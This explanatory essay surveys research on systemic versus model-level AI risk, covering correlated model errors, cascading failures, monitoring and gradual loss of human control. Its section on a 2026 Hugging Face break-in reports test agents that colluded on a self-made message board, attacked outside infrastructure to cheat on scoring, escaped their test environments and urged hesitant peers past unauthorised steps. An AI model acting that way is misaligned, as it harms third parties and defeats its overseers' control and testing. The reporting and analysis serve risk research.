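Alignment can itself cause harm. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, which favour replies that seem helpful and uncontroversial. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that this training also narrows the range of ideas a model expresses and rewards it for agreeing with the user. Normative centralisation arises because alignment has worked. A government buys a model that follows the values its developer wrote down, which differ from the government's own.

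A harm caused by alignment methods can still lie in the model. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o too eager to agree with its users, and OpenAI partly corrected the behaviour with a single decision to withdraw the update. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that the incentives in training remain. A funder who wants to reduce belief reinforcement would still have good reason to support a team that works on training.

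The paper's evidence is also uneven. It holds that all seven failure modes are already visible to some degree, but its argument about power concentration relies heavily on an analogy with states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers. One of its main examples of the epistemic flood is a set of robocalls in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice and reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire. The calls came from a single deceptive campaign, and the paper accepts that a model that refused to impersonate people would have prevented it. The robocalls are therefore not evidence for the paper's larger, plausible worry that honest, permissible content could arrive faster than journalists and officials can check it.

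Sources disagree even about the boundary with model-level harm. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, a version of the argument for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats discrimination as a model-level harm, whereas Hacker and colleagues count it as systemic. Applying the second question suggests that each is right about a different harm. A biased hiring model wrongs the first applicant it marks down, even if only one employer uses it. If every employer rejects an applicant because they all use that model, the applicant also loses the chance to try elsewhere, a further harm that depends on many employers using the same model.

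### An agency with too many good comments

In the clearest example from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, a public agency invites comments. Suppose the agency checks every commenter's identity, so nobody can pose as a thousand people, and nearly everyone then starts using AI to write their comments. Each comment comes from a real citizen, is well argued and breaks no rule.

In a hypothetical example, five officials can each read 40 comments a day. A typical proposal used to attract 2,000 comments, which took them ten working days to read. Now that a comment takes two minutes to produce instead of an evening, 60,000 arrive, which would take 300 working days. Hiring more readers would solve only part of the problem. Officials used to treat a long, coherent comment as a rough sign that its author knew the subject or cared a good deal about it. When anyone can produce one in two minutes, officials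 can read every comment and still misjudge what the public wants.

The harm would remain if every model behaved exactly as intended, and it might grow, because a better model would help more people write better comments. The harm comes from large numbers of comments, since one AI-assisted comment does no damage and may help someone who finds writing hard. But without identity checks, one determined person could send thousands, so the harm depends more on the number of comments than on the number of users.

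A single developer could do little. It might notice and block an account producing ten thousand comments, which would help when one person is behind the flood but not when 60,000 citizens each want one comment. If it refused to draft comments at all, most of its users would switch to another model, and those who couldn't would lose their help.

That leaves the agency and the legislature that sets its duties, but their obvious responses have drawbacks. Agencies often have a legal duty to accept and process what people send. They could use AI to sort the comments, but a biased sorter would skew which views officials hear. Charging a fee or requiring a complicated form would reduce the volume but favour people who can afford lawyers. Software that detects AI-written text is less accurate when the text has been lightly edited, and in any case these comments express what real citizens think.

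This example therefore belongs in a programme on societal risk, and a project on it would have to study the agency. The example is hypothetical, so we don't yet know how serious the problem is. The paper's nearest real case did not need advanced tools. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert substantial staff time from running elections to finding documents. This shows that lawful paperwork can disrupt a public office, but not how much AI adds to the danger.

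### Safety as a property of the whole system

Engineers have argued along similar lines for decades. System safety, a discipline that Nancy Leveson did much to develop, tries to identify hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm, and eliminate or control them. Dobbe (2025) applies it to AI in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. On this view, people can judge safety only by looking at the whole system, including the software, its operators, the organisation's aims and the people affected. Dobbe complains that AI researchers often mistake reliability for safety.

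A part that is reliable in one system can contribute to a disaster in another. Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX and cited the subsystem's success in a military tanker as evidence that it was safe. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways that nobody told the pilots about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. They add that, more generally, accidents can happen even when no component has failed.

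Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, uses this argument against the safety frameworks in which AI companies set danger thresholds for their own models. An international standard defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. Companies use the frameworks mainly to check whether a model stays within limits they chose themselves. Singhal calls this security, and argues that a company could follow its framework exactly while the wider system remained unsafe.

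Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reach a similar conclusion by considering what information is available to a model. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link, may look like any other email about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the linked page, which the model writing the email has no access to. The model could reliably refuse such requests only by refusing to write emails at all. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for example in email scanners. Their argument has weakened since, because a single AI agent may now write the email, build the page and collect the passwords, which gives it information about the whole fraud. But a careful attacker can divide the work among several agents so that no single agent's task reveals the fraud.

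All of these writers see some use in work on models. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material, and say their argument is mainly about misuse. Kroll and colleagues consider good results on model tests necessary but not sufficient. Singhal accepts that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can lower real risk.

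The system-safety argument holds that safety always belongs to the whole system. That applies as much to a model that helps make a nerve agent as to 60,000 comments, so a funder can't use the argument to tell the two kinds of case apart. It gives a funder good reason to distrust a proposal that offers a test score as proof of safety, but it doesn't show where a grant would achieve the most.

### The case for changing the model

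The strongest reason to start with the model is that a single model may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A model that helps someone release a pathogen, or that escapes human control, could kill a great many people even if every other model behaved well. Better institutions might limit the damage, but they might come too late. For such harms the answer to the second question is no, and a programme that excluded them as merely "model-level" would leave out some of the worst outcomes.

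Developers are also few and reachable. The EU's Code of Practice was drafted with only a handful of companies in mind, whereas a country may have thousands of hospitals, courts and public offices. One company can change a model for all its users at once. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that defences outside the model "impose a great cost on the rest of society". For example, now that any video may be AI-generated, everyone has to learn new ways of judging what is real. Where a change to the model would work, it could take much less effort than getting everyone else to adapt.

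Cullen O'Keefe concludes in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the setting where people use it. Choosing the best place for each measure takes skill, and a blanket rule favoring one place doesn't help.

This case depends on knowing what to change, and current tests are a weak guide to that. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, or standard tests, and found that 81 per cent covered only known risks with triggers fixed in advance. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Scores can also mislead about harm in use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (98 per cent) and hateful requests (95 per cent). But after adjusting for how often people make such requests,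 Yu and colleagues estimated about one unsafe answer per 100,000 queries for self-harm and seven for hate.

Specialists in catastrophic misuse also look partly beyond the model. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) concentrate on cyber, biological and similar threats, but they assess the model together with its tools and interfaces because attackers use the whole system. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, meanwhile, call alignment necessary and say that it would directly reduce some of their seven risks. They add that working institutions are needed to decide what counts as safe and to check that developers comply.

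With so much common ground, the fourth question is partly about cost. A legal principle holds that responsibility should fall on the "least cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Narayanan and Kapoor invoke it when they discuss who should monitor misuse, and a research programme could use it too. Applicants who want to study changes in a thousand schools should explain why changing three models would not be enough. Those who want to retrain a model should explain what happens when users switch to another.

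### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages on a board they had set up themselves. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. Some agents put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the rest, and together the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone.

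The answer to the first question suggests that the harm in the Hugging Face break-in lay in the models. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, so the break-in would not have happened if every model had behaved as intended. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. An applicant could still easily present the break-in as systemic risk, since it involved hundreds of agents and behaviour that spread from one to another.

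The number of agents makes the second question harder. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes most of the activity to a single unreleased model and roughly 5 per cent to another, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harm needed many agents, but they were mostly copies of one model in one company's experiment. Testing a single copy would still have been misleading, because some agents refused on ethical grounds and others carried on in their place, according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. If 99 per cent of agents would refuse, a group of 1,200 would still contain about a dozen that would not. Agents also influenced one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that hesitated over an unauthorised step and went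 ahead after another agent told it to. Developers therefore need to test models in groups, though this is still work on their own models.

OpenAI could probably have prevented this incident on its own. It found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its public product. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. These findings come from OpenAI's own tests, and METR did not examine the safeguards. Both measures belong to the product and the company, and neither requires retraining the model. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company also missed or did not act on several earlier signs that its agents were escaping their test environments.

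As with Uber, the answer is different for this kind of incident in general. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon, and it can't retrain those models. Other developers would have to take similar precautions, and platforms such as Hugging Face would have to fix the weaknesses that agents exploit. Outsiders also need better evidence about causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether such behaviour results from particular training runs and whether a developer's planned fixes would address it.

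The incident is best classed as a model-level risk that a company's poor safeguards made worse, since neither METR nor OpenAI describes a sector that stopped working because of it. It was still serious, and one of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last.

The result would be different if agents from ten developers, working for thousands of customers, had all used Hugging Face lawfully and as instructed, and their combined traffic had shut it down for a week. No model would have misbehaved, the harm would need many users, and no single developer could remove it. A funder could therefore send two sound proposals about the same company to different programmes. A project to test whether groups of agents persuade one another to break rules belongs with model safety, while a project to find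 out which hospitals, banks and laboratories rely on Hugging Face, and how long each could manage without it, belongs with societal risk.

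## Explaining how one failure becomes many

Suppose 30 of a region's hospitals stop triaging patients properly in the same week. They may all use the same faulty model. Or one hospital may have failed and diverted its patients, overwhelming its neighbours. The hospitals' AI agents may have reacted to one another's bed bookings until no agent would release a bed. Or the hospitals may have spent ten years replacing nurses with software, so that a fault the nurses would once have caught disrupted triage at all 30. Buying several different models would help against a faulty model but would do little to stop diverted patients from overwhelming other hospitals. A research agenda therefore has to name the mechanism, meaning the steps that lead from one failure to many.

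### A fault that many organisations share

With common exposure, organisations fail together because they depend on the same component. Take N hospitals that each fail with probability p in a given month, and let ρ be the correlation between any two hospitals' failures. If ρ is 0 they fail independently, and if it is 1 they always fail together. The share of hospitals that fail varies from month to month, and its variance is:

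p(1 − p)[1/N + ρ(1 − 1/N)]

The 1/N inside the brackets comes from each hospital's own variation, which averages out as the number of hospitals grows. The other term comes from the correlation between pairs of hospitals. There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, almost N², and the variance of the share divides their total contribution by N², so nearly all of ρ remains. As N grows, the variance falls toward ρp(1 − p) but never below it. At a correlation of only 0.05, the failing share among 100 hospitals varies as much as it would among about 17 independent ones, and adding more hospitals can never reduce the variance below that of 20 independent ones.

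Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a month. The table compares independent failures with a case where half of that 1 per cent comes from a shared fault that stops every hospital at once, so ρ is about 0.5.

| 100 hospitals, each with a 1% monthly chance of failing | Independent failures | Half the risk from a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number failing in a month | 1 | 1 |
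| Standard deviation of the failing share | 1 percentage point | 7 percentage points |
| The same, with 1,000 hospitals | 0.3 percentage points | 7 percentage points |
| Chance that 20 or more of the 100 fail in one month | About 2 in 10²⁰ | About 0.5% |

An inspector who looked at one hospital at a time would find the same 1 per cent risk in both cases. Past records may not help much either, because there is a 55 per cent chance that the shared fault never occurs in ten years. If it never did, the hospitals would seem to fail independently and at half their true rate.

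The correlation alone doesn't determine how bad the worst month could be. A correlation of about 0.09 could mean that in one month out of ten, every hospital has a 10 per cent chance of failing. It could also mean that a shared fault stops all 100 about once in 90 years. Failure of the whole region at once is the main danger in the second case, but practically never happens in the first. Researchers therefore have to find out what the hospitals share, and can't just estimate the correlation from past failures.

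Nagaraj and Lee prove a related result about the worst outcomes for a fleet of AI agents that share a model. They add up the harm from independent errors by each agent and from a shock that hits all of them. They then calculate the expected shortfall, which is the average harm in the worst 5 per cent of episodes. In their illustration, independent errors average 0.15 units of harm per agent, and a shock that strikes in 3 per cent of episodes adds 1 unit per agent, so the overall average is 0.18. In a very large fleet, the independent errors average out to about 0.15 in every episode, so the worst 5 per cent of episodes include all those with a shock. Shocks occur in three-fifths of these worst episodes, which makes the expected shortfall 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shock, the expected shortfall would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

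### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Hospitals that buy from different developers lower ρ only if the developers' models fail on different patients. The evidence so far suggests that different models' failures overlap a good deal, though most of it comes from test questions and none from organisations that failed together.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It covers the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face's public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on Stanford's, Helm. For each pair of models, it measures how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm the average was 60 per cent, against 33 per cent if models picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face it was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent. Models from the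 same company or with the same architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If everyone in a sector chooses the best model available, their models are therefore more likely to give the same wrong answer when they are wrong.

Comparing models' shared errors with random guessing can overstate how similar the models are, because a question may have one tempting wrong answer that models with nothing else in common would choose. Still, some of the overlap is hard to explain this way. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

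They also simulated a job market, using real résumés and letting each firm interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent got none. Shared error probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because all the firms were filling the same job and even perfect screeners would have agreed about who was unsuitable. If all 20 firms had agreed completely, 75 per cent of applicants would have had no interview. The simulation shows that applying to more firms helps much less when the firms' models agree, but it doesn't show how many rejections were mistakes.

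Models also make similar errors in forecasting, where their answers have more room to differ. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes, to GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and was about the same after Spiro removed the 27 per cent of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula for the variance of an average, combining three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces error variance by about 15 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if the errors were independent.

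But the way Spiro measures error raises the correlation. Spiro defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so the errors of two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have a correlation of 1. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research, not from these questions. The three models are also old. The study is worth repeating with current models and individual human forecasts on the same questions.

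Spiro also looked for signs that people had begun to copy the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the human forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but mostly because both moved towards the truth. The remaining effect was small and not statistically significant. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, so this is only weak evidence that people are not copying models.

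If models from different developers can fail alike, buyers need a way other than comparing developers to tell which ones will. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared failures from ordinary chat. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of answers through a file compressor. Two texts with the same patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They removed the effects of length and of which characters appeared, then used the remainder to measure how differently two models write.

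Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and for how similar the answers were in meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22, and it fell to about −0.1 when they used stronger models to measure meaning. The practical gain was also modest. When groups of five models voted, the groups rated most diverse by this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups. The method is inexpensive and doesn't require access to a model's internals, so a hospital group could try it before buying a second product to check the first. Tieman and Markou did not test agents that use tools.

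Developers may be making the overlap worse by training their models on the output of a few leading ones (distillation). Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) studied the effect on security in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. They measured how many different attacks it takes to break a given share of a group of models, since a group whose members all have the same weakness may fall to a single attack. After ten small models had trained on the output of the same "teacher" model, robustness fell by an average of 5.3 per cent for each model but by 15 per cent for the group. In a group of eight larger models, the average number of attacks needed to break all of them fell from 5.4 to 4.1. These counts are upper limits, because the search may have missed more efficient attacks. Even so, testing each model separately would have greatly understated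 the group's loss of robustness.

Shared data can also cause shared failures. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) works out mathematically when a developer can avoid this. Sometimes a model's mistake depends on random choices made during training, such as its starting values. Training several models on the same data with different random choices can then produce models that err on different cases. Other mistakes occur because the data lack the relevant examples, and retraining on the same data doesn't prevent them.

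Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare condition. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37 per cent chance of including no patient with the condition. If it includes none, every model trained on that sample may miss the condition. With 5,000 records, the chance of including none falls to 0.7 per cent. If five developers each collected their own 1,000 records, the chance that all five samples lacked the condition would also be 0.7 per cent. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, some increase in data of this kind is unavoidable. A project on common exposure in health care might therefore learn more from asking where developers got their patient records than from counting developers.

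### One failure that causes the next

Contagion needs no shared component. A hospital that fails may send its patients to neighbours with no spare beds, which then fail in turn. If each failure causes R others on average, one failure leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. For R below 1, the expected total, including the original failure, is:

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

If each failure causes an average of R further failures, one initial failure leads to a total of 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 20 when R is 0.95. When R is close to 1, a small error in measuring it can therefore double the forecast. Common exposure can also start many chains at once. If a shared fault stops ten hospitals and R is 0.5, about 20 will fail in total, or slightly fewer because some chains will reach the same hospital.

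At R = 1 the sum is no longer finite. A real sector has a limited number of members, but when R is above 1, a single failure has a substantial chance of reaching a large share of them, however big the sector is. Nagaraj and Lee use a standard model with random links between members, in which the share S that a large outbreak reaches is the solution of S = 1 − e^(−RS). This share is about 31 per cent at R = 1.2 and 80 per cent at R = 2. S is also the chance that one random failure starts a large outbreak. At R = 1.2, about two in three initial failures therefore die out after doing little damage, so nobody can conclude from a few small incidents in a region that R is below 1.

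For AI agents, R is the average number of other agents that one failing agent causes to fail. It is roughly the number of agents each one is connected to, multiplied by the chance that a failure passes along a connection. With four connections and a 20 per cent chance, R is 0.8. Dividing the agents into isolated groups limits how far a failure can spread from a single starting point, but it helps less against an attacker who can start failures in several groups at once.

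Failures can also spread through messages between agents, because a compromised agent can persuade others to do something harmful, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. Suppose technical links give R = 0.8 and persuasion alone would give 0.4. If a persuaded agent can then spread the problem by either route, the two add up to 1.2, and a company that had checked only its technical links would wrongly think it was below the threshold of 1. If a persuaded agent can pass on only the persuasion, overall R is the larger figure, 0.8, and the outbreak stays small. Nagaraj and Lee think that persuaded agents will usually be able to spread the problem by both routes when they write to files that other agents read. This depends on how particular products work, and researchers could test it.

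### Agents that react to one another

Feedback arises when agents respond to the combined effects of one another's actions. Suppose thousands of households let AI agents decide when to charge their cars. The price of electricity rises to 10 per cent above normal, so the agents postpone charging, and the drop in demand pushes the price to 8 per cent below normal. The agents then all start charging, which pushes the price to 6.4 per cent above normal, and the swings gradually die out. If the agents react more strongly, so that each swing is 1.2 times as large as the last, a price 10 per cent above normal is followed by one 12 per cent below and then one 14.4 per cent above. The swings keep growing until something stops them, perhaps a power cut. This can happen even though no agent has a fault and each is trying to save its owner money.

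Testing one charging agent alone would miss this behaviour. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls such behaviour emergent, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact and nobody could deduce it from one part alone. In one of the paper's scenarios, agents that trade electricity follow one another and make the market volatile. Such scenarios help researchers find risks to investigate, but don't show how likely those risks are.

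Nagaraj and Lee model feedback by letting each agent's harm depend partly on the average harm caused by the others, with a strength λ between 0 and 1. This feedback multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1/(1 − λ), so λ = 0.5 doubles it. If λ is constant and the agents have no shared shock, a large fleet does more harm on average, but the amount is about the same each time because the agents' independent errors still average out. Interaction alone therefore does not create a systemic risk in this model.

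The danger is much greater if λ rises under stress. Suppose agents defer to one another a little in calm periods (λ = 0.2) and a great deal in a crisis (λ = 0.8). The multiplier rises from 1.25 to 5, and average harm quadruples across the fleet at once. This happens even if every agent runs on a different model and their errors are independent. The agents share only the circumstances that make them defer to one another, and using a wider range of models would not change those circumstances.

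The early experimental evidence is mixed. Nagaraj and Lee cite 2025 work by Hansen and Lee, who put language models through a trading experiment originally designed for financial professionals. The models followed their own private information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals, and were less likely to follow the crowd. But when told to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd in some cases where doing so was profitable. So λ depends partly on the instructions a company writes. Nagaraj and Lee's result depends on λ rising under stress, which they say no experiment has yet tested. They suggest repeating the experiment with less time or with conflicting information. This would be fairly cheap to do, and a finding that λ does not rise would also be useful.

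### Harm that detection comes too late to stop

A hospital might hope to catch shared failures by monitoring its AI and reversing bad decisions. Nagaraj and Lee argue that for irreversible harm this cannot reduce the part of the risk that the whole fleet shares. In their model, a fraction g of the agents is exposed to a shared shock. An exposed agent causes an irreversible harm of size θ with probability φ when the shock strikes and φ₀ otherwise, while an unexposed agent always has probability φ₀. Prevention of strength c, between 0 and 1, reduces the extra probability that the shock brings. For a very large fleet, the average harm per agent in the worst 5 per cent of episodes is:

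θφ₀ + θg(φ − φ₀)(1 − c) × (probability of the shock ÷ 0.05)

If the shock strikes in 3 per cent of episodes, the last factor is 0.6. Suppose also that θ is 1, 80 per cent of agents are exposed, and the shock raises the chance of harm from 1 to 50 per cent. The result is then about 0.25. Halving the exposed share lowers it to 0.13, as does prevention of strength 0.5. The formula includes neither fleet size nor detection. Nagaraj and Lee call the result a floor and conclude that lowering it requires measures taken in advance, such as removing an agent's ability to do the harm or reducing dependence on one model.

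The formula omits detection because the model assumes that detection acts only after the irreversible action, and so can't prevent it. Whether this assumption is realistic depends on the case. Software that blocks a mistaken drug order before a nurse gives the dose works by detecting an error, but the model would have to count it as prevention. The theorem is therefore an argument against relying on checks that come too late. A company whose monitors act before the harmful step can reasonably reply that the theorem doesn't apply to those monitors.

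This version of the model also treats the shock as a single episode. In practice the harm may take days to unfold, and a hospital that notices the first deaths can warn the others to switch the product off. A later chapter of the monograph follows events over time and reaches the same conclusion, but again by assuming that controls during operation can't change the rate of irreversible events. To find out how much detection could help, researchers would need to measure how long it takes to notice the first harm and how much of the total harm happens after that. If most of the harm occurs within minutes, as it might with automated payments, Nagaraj and Lee are close to right, but in a triage failure that lasts a week, good monitoring could save many patients.

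Nagaraj and Lee chose their figures for illustration, as they did in their triage example. They describe estimating such quantities from real fleets as the main open problem. A funder can use their formulas to identify which quantities to measure, but nobody can yet use them to estimate how large the risk is.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Contagion, feedback and a hidden shared fault can all produce the same number of failures, so monthly counts of hospital failures may not distinguish them. Nagaraj and Lee compare this with a well-known difficulty in economics, where researchers often can't tell whether people who behave alike are influencing one another or responding to the same conditions. When failures cluster, the evidence on US banks is a reason to look for a common exposure before inferring that they spread.

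Researchers can make progress in telling a shared fault from contagion if something varies between organisations. Suppose a vendor updates its triage model in half of a region's hospitals on Monday and in the other half on Thursday. If failures in each group begin after its update, a shared fault is the likely cause. If failures spread to hospitals that receive diverted patients, including some that use another vendor, contagion is more likely. To test for feedback, researchers could change how strongly some agents respond to others, or which agents can message one another, and see whether the agents' behaviour becomes less alike.

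A proposal should describe its mechanism in enough detail for evidence to contradict it. "AI failures could cascade through the health system" is too vague to test. A better version would be "A faulty update reaches 60 hospitals within an hour. Those without triage nurses divert a third of their patients, and any neighbouring hospital with less than 10 per cent of its beds free then has to divert patients too." Researchers can check the number in each step. If most hospitals have more than 10 per cent of their beds free, the chain stops early.

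### Slow loss of human control

People could also lose control of their institutions because AI does its work well, even if no model fails. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why economies and governments broadly serve people. One is explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other, which they think is more important, is that institutions need people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US national output and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so firms depend on people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

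If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, competition pushes firms and governments to use it. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and governments fear falling behind rival countries. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call the result power concentration. Elections may continue, but a government that relies on taxes from AI companies loses less by ignoring its voters. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are richer than before but have little say, and an extreme one, in which they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. The milder outcome would be easy to mistake for success, since output would be growing and public services might be improving.

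Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution could correct another. If a government taxed AI companies and gave the money to people who had lost their jobs, they argue, people would depend on the government for their income just when the government depended less on them. They also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. On this account, making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because the designers' employers face the same pressures.

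*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow way AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the paper's accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs, gradually weaken society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". The trigger could be something that a healthier society would have survived. The paper contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, on which AI causes the catastrophe through a sudden, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a system far more intelligent than people.

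To see how this might work, suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 10, and AI-related harms reduce that capacity by 1 each year. A shock of size 4 does no lasting damage in the first year but causes a collapse after seven, when the capacity is down to 3. An investigator who looked only at the shock would miss most of the cause. But if institutions repair the damage as fast as it occurs, the capacity stays at 10. The hypothesis therefore depends on repair being slower than damage, and whether it is could differ between, say, courts and electricity grids.

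The two accounts are easy to confuse. Kasirzadeh's requires a trigger and ends in collapse, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account, institutions may keep working very efficiently while people lose influence over them. A research programme that defines systemic risk as the breakdown of a sector would include the collapse but might exclude the loss of influence, so its researchers should decide whether they want to exclude it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places both under gradual loss of control, which it treats as unintentional and as involving many AI systems. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen outside the model, including ensuring that people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

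Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, form movements, pass laws and refuse to use products. Jedlička argues that a society sliding into catastrophe "without meaningful opposition" would be historically unusual, and that the future will likely contain more conflict and reversals than either account allows. That conflict could itself be severe. Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people's expectations of advanced AI cause before the technology arrives.

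The objection is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues. They discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and regulation, and ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They argue that AI weakens these responses. A strike achieves little when an employer can replace the strikers with software, and a government with automated surveillance may be able to stop a protest before it starts. They give this as a reason to expect resistance to fail but don't estimate how often it would, and Jedlička is right that the outcome depends on how often it does.

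They disagree largely about timing. People may be able to change course if they object strongly while employers and governments still need them, but if life gets more comfortable for most people while they lose their bargaining power, they may not object until it is too late. Neither side has much evidence. Researchers could study industries where machines have already replaced most workers, such as docks and printing, and compare when the workers began to organise with when employers could first manage without them.

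## Turning a concern about a sector into a research question

The claim "Finance relies too much on AI" may well be true, but nobody could show that it is false as worded. It doesn't specify who relies on what, how much reliance is too much, or what would go wrong. To make it testable, a researcher has to decide what to study (the unit of analysis), what to measure (the indicator), what to compare the measurement with, and which result would count against the concern.

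Suppose many banks use the same AI model to screen payments for fraud. A testable question would be:

> On days when the model is unavailable for more than two hours, do banks that depend on it delay more payments overnight than banks that use something else, and do the delayed payments reach 5 per cent of all payments in the country?

Both halves of the question measure the share of payments delayed, the first by comparing banks on a given day and the second across the national payment system. If the dependent banks delay no more payments than the others, their dependence does little harm, at least in outages of this length. If they delay many more but the national share stays at 1 per cent, the problem is confined to those banks. The 5 per cent threshold is a judgement, preferably made with the people who run the payment system. The researcher should set it before collecting data, because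 it is easy to find a threshold afterwards that the results cross.

### Reliance on AI in law and medicine

The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, wrote *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* for applicants to its grants programme. The sample problem statement, a useful one to practise on, is about how to classify and monitor reliance on AI models, and which tools might support "adequate reliance" on the legal and medical information they produce.

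According to the statement, the concern matters because chatbots that offer legal and medical advice are spreading and may shape more critical decisions within two to five years. The statement also acknowledges benefits such as lower costs and wider access. It adds that public bodies and industry associations lack figures on how much people use models for this information, standard measures of appropriate reliance, and scenarios for how the two sectors would function. Existing tests such as MedQA and LegalBench measure what a model can do, but there is little data on what people do with its answers.

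The statement isn't yet a research question, but this is a minor criticism because applicants were meant to develop it into one. The institute concedes that the possible large-scale harms are unclear, and it doesn't describe how medicine or law would fail. The statement also lacks a unit of analysis, a comparison and a level at which reliance becomes excessive. Its main evidence of adoption is OpenAI's figure that more than 90 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use GPT-4, which could include a company where only one team uses it, to draft slogans.

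"Reliance" also covers two problems, which the institute describes elsewhere in the same document. People may act on wrong outputs, or they may be unprepared when the AI becomes unavailable. A solicitor who checks every citation is fairly safe from the model's errors but may still miss a court deadline during an outage. A question about unavailability in medicine might read:

> When an AI model that sorts patients' messages by urgency is unavailable, how far does the share of urgent messages answered within four hours fall in the general practices that use it, compared with practices in the same region that sort messages by hand? What share of the region's practices would have to use the model before an outage left fewer than 75 per cent of the region's urgent messages answered in time?

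| Urgent messages answered within four hours (invented figures) | Ordinary day | Day of the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Practices using the model | 90% | 70% |
| Practices sorting by hand | 84% | 82% |

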